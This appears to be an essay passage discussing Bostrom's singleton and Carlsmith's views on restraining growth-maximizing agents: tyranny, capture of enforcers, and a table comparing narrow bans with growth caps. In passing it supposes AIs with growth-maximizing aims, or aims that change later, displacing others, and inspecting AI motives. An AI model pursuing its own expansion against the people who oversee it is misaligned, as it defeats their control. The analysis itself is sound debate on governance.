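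Any singleton could solve global coordination problems. Bostrom thinks one might prevent arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, and the concentration of power in the first state or person to obtain a decisive technology. It could also carry out his policy of taxes and subsidies, which a smaller power might abandon if it foresaw its neighbours overtaking it.

He also proposes a way to enforce a law on ships that have already left Earth. The singleton could send out only colonists with a basic desire to obey its fundamental laws, one of which would require that their descendants share the desire. It could delay settlement until it knew how to guarantee this. The singleton would then be checking minds before launch instead of policing ships, so enforcement would depend on how reliable the check is.

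Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, citing the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states. He treated this as an open question and didn't claim that every singleton would be good.

### Tyranny, stagnation and error

A failed state does limited damage, partly because it has neighbours. Its people can leave, its neighbours' inventions can reach it, and a better-run country can show its people what they are missing or overtake its government. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would face none of these pressures. If it had good enough surveillance and mind control to suppress internal challenges, it might last forever.

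Carlsmith has similar fears about the control needed to hold back growth maximizers. He compares it to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He warns that supporters of central control tend to imagine their favourite version of it. They might instead get a totalitarian version, or one that is merely incompetent and homogeneous and keeps newcomers out as guilds and monopolies do. Such an authority could block discoveries for centuries without anyone finding out what they would have been.

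Carlsmith also doubts whether such control is possible, because selection happens at many levels at once. Suppose an enforcing body has twenty equal departments and one of them cares mainly about its own expansion. If that department's budget grows 5 percentage points a year faster than the others', it will have half the total budget after about 59 years. Even though the body had stopped growth maximizers outside it, one would have developed within it. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would have to regulate its internal affairs to prevent this.

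Capture makes the problem worse, because a growth maximizer would pay more to control an enforcer that has more power over every competitor. Control of an agency that inspects bakeries is worth little to anyone except bakers, but control of an agency that sets everybody's growth rate would be worth more than any business. Making the enforcer stronger therefore reduces the risk that a rival will defy it but increases the damage if a rival takes it over.

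### What competition might preserve

The case for taking these risks depends partly on how bad unrestrained competition would be. An audience member suggested to Carlsmith that competition often rewards goodness, since firms succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith accepted that competition has benefits, but replied that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them. Unconscious machines could trade paperclips and staples very efficiently without anyone enjoying the results.

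He still thinks people may exaggerate how bleak a world of growth maximizers would be. Its inhabitants would keep learning. They might be conscious, if consciousness comes with any mind able to model itself, and they might be as varied as the species in an ecosystem. He is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty, and thinks any cooperation might not extend to the weak. There would still be wars. He compares the result to wild nature, about which people disagree, and concludes that it could plausibly be bad enough that nobody should simply let it happen.

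Bostrom also considers the hope that art and play might survive because they are hard to fake. A peacock's large tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it, and wit or musical skill might similarly prove the quality of a mind. Bostrom doubts that this would last. Advanced minds may not reproduce sexually, and an auditor who could inspect them directly would use fewer resources than a display. Some displays also have no value in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs on the Pacific coast of North America destroyed large amounts of wealth.

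We can compare the dangers using the estimate of the reader who expected unrestrained growth maximizers to reduce the future's value by about 20%. If that estimate were right, and a permanent tyranny would lose everything, a singleton with more than a one-in-five chance of becoming one would be worse than leaving the maximizers unrestrained, even if it otherwise worked perfectly. Both the 20% and the total loss are guesses. The calculation also changes if people need strong worldwide control anyway, for example to stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy everything, a possibility Carlsmith raises.

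### Narrow prohibitions and general limits

The power needed to enforce a rule depends heavily on what the rule restricts. The table compares four kinds.

| Rule | What inspectors must check | Who has reason to resist | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on one practice, such as child labour | The places where it happens | Those who profit from it | Every other way to gain ground |
| Ban on creating AIs with growth-maximizing aims | The aims of the most capable AIs | Owners who want such AIs | Human growth maximizers, and AIs whose aims change later |
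| Ban on holding more than 5% of all resources | The largest owners | Those near the limit | Many small growth maximizers growing together |
| Cap on everyone's growth | Everything that every competitor owns | Anyone able to grow faster than the cap | How competitors use what they have |

A growth cap protects the widest range of values, but it needs by far the strongest enforcer. The authorities would have to measure every competitor's wealth, including hidden wealth, and take away any excess. Even hospitals and universities could have reason to resist. A limit on size would need much less power, because fewer than twenty owners can each hold more than 5% of total wealth. It would help keep any one competitor from outgrowing the enforcer, but it wouldn't stop many small growth maximizers from gradually displacing everyone else.

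An audience member asked Carlsmith whether it would be enough to ban locust-like values and let all other values compete. He agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of values were dangerous. But competitors could also gain an advantage by deceiving people, being careless, or caring little whether their descendants shared their values, and he thought lawmakers would have to consider each one. The ban would also require a reliable way to examine motives, which may be feasible for AI systems but would be alarming if governments used it on people.

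Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the best futures probably need a good deal of restraint on growth maximizers, despite the dangers. Another questioner compared this to the targeted limits that liberal democracies already place on capitalism. Carlsmith largely accepted the comparison and said that the true answer may sometimes be boring. The comparison supports narrow rules, but democracies have applied them to competitors who mostly shared some human values and grew slowly enough for legislatures to respond.

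### Rivals that no rule can reach

A singleton on Earth could not bind another civilization. When a questioner asked Carlsmith whether people who had limited their own competitiveness would lose if they met aliens who hadn't, he answered that they would lose to a fully developed power-maximizing civilization, or get drawn into a wasteful arms race with it.

He doesn't expect the meeting to happen. He thinks the most natural reason nobody has seen aliens is that life is extremely rare and the universe extremely large, and he would not be surprised if no one else were within reach. He said the reasoning behind the opposite view was much more elaborate than his own, and admitted that he might be wrong.

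If he is wrong, narrow rules are also safer than general ones. A ban on child labour or fraud would hardly affect how quickly a civilization spread through space. A general limit on expansion would protect the civilization's members from one another but leave more of space to outsiders.
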